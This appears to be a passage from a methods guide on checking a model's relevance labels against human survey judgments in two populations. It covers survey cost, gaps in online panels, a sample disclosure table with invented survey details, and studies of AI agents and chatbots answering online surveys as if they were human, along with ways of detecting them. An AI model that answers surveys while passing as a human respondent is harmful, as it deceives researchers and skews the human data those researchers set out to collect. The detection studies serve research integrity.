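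Community Alignment found that a model's ordinary answers to a prompt are so alike that people's choices among them reveal little, so it deliberately generated answers that differed. This approach is useful for collecting relevance judgments because people can't show that they care about birth order if every answer they can choose ignores it.

### Cost, coverage and answers written by AI

Asking 100 people about each of 200 features costs only about $1,300 before platform fees, if each answer takes 20 seconds and the tester pays $12 an hour. Translation, trial interviews and recruiting people outside online panels are likely to cost more.

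Those people matter because online panels miss anyone without a reliable connection, who will often be poorer, older or more rural. Suppose 30% of B is offline, and half of those online call birth order relevant. That half makes up 35% of the population, and the offline group could add anything from 0 to 30 points, so the true figure lies between 35% and 65% however large the online sample is. Weighting by age helps only if offline people think like online people of the same age. A few dozen telephone or in-person interviews with offline people would narrow the range more than thousands of extra online answers.

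Online respondents may also use a chatbot to answer the question. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in surveys convincingly, and concluded that a coherent answer is no longer evidence that the respondent is human. How often this happens in practice is disputed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that such warnings confuse people who get help from a chatbot with agents that complete surveys on their own, which are much harder to run on a platform that tracks its members. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a large recruitment platform, and another used to advise it.

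Recent measurements support the distinction:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | ChatGPT help in 712,930 Prolific submissions by 408 weekly ChatGPT users | 1.0% of submissions |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Respondents failing at least one of five tests for AI agents | 6% on Prolific, 9–20% on five other platforms, 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
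| Preprint funded by Prolific, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* | Responses flagged by Prolific's own detector | Under 1% across 12 companies, about 16% on Mechanical Turk |

The first study gives the most direct evidence, because the workers had donated their chat histories. It may still miss some AI assistance, since three-quarters of them also used other AI services. The agent tests may overcount agents, because a person who pastes text can fail them. People the researchers watched in person failed 2.4% of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate on Prolific. Higher estimates can rest on weaker evidence. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people also copy text for reasons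 unrelated to AI.

AI-written answers are especially harmful here because they pull the human labels towards the skew the tester is trying to measure. Suppose 60% of B calls birth order relevant and AI-written answers always call it irrelevant. The measured share falls to 59.4% if 1% of answers come from AI, to 56.4% if 6% do, and to 35.4% if 41% do, which reverses the majority label. The annotator model would then seem to agree with B, because the tester would partly be comparing it with other models.

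A tester can reduce the risk by choosing the platform carefully and checking the answers. Relevance questions are mostly multiple choice, but Prolific's detector for AI-written text covers only open questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Asking everyone to type a short reason for one answer would help. Unnatural typing patterns were the best single sign of an agent in the tests by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, and no one in their in-person sample showed them. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, so a worker having been paid doesn't show that they answered without assistance. All the workers in the chat-history study lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so the 1% figure may not apply elsewhere.

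### What a test report should disclose

The table shows what a report on the test of 200 pairs about Robin could disclose so that readers can rescore the test with other labels. The failure and error rates come from the earlier example, and the survey details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target populations | A and B, scored separately |
| Pairs | 160 differ in something like the weather, 40 in Robin's birth order |
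| Annotator model | Name, version, date and full prompt; wrote all the changes and labelled them irrelevant |
| Question | Full wording in both languages, with "yes", "no" and "it depends" |
| Translation | Two translators, one back-translation, ten trial interviews in each population |
| Human sample | 120 adults per population, half of them over 50; a third of B's sample interviewed in person |
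| Checks for AI-written answers | Typing patterns on one open question; four people in A and five in B replaced |
| Birth order in A | 10% yes, 85% no, 5% "it depends" |
| Birth order in B | 65% yes (95% interval 56–74%), 25% no, 10% "it depends"; 80% yes among people over 50, 50% among younger people |
| B's majority verdicts | Wrong if Robin is the eldest, not wrong if Robin is the middle child |
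| Check of the other changes | 30 of the 160 sampled at random; no majority in A or B called any of them relevant |
| Failures by the annotator's labels | Model 1: 16%; Model 2: 5% |
| Failures by A's majority labels | Model 1: 16%; Model 2: 5% |
| Errors by B's majority labels | Model 1: 12%; Model 2: 23% |
| Not covered | Kinship, Robin's sex, and people who speak neither survey language |
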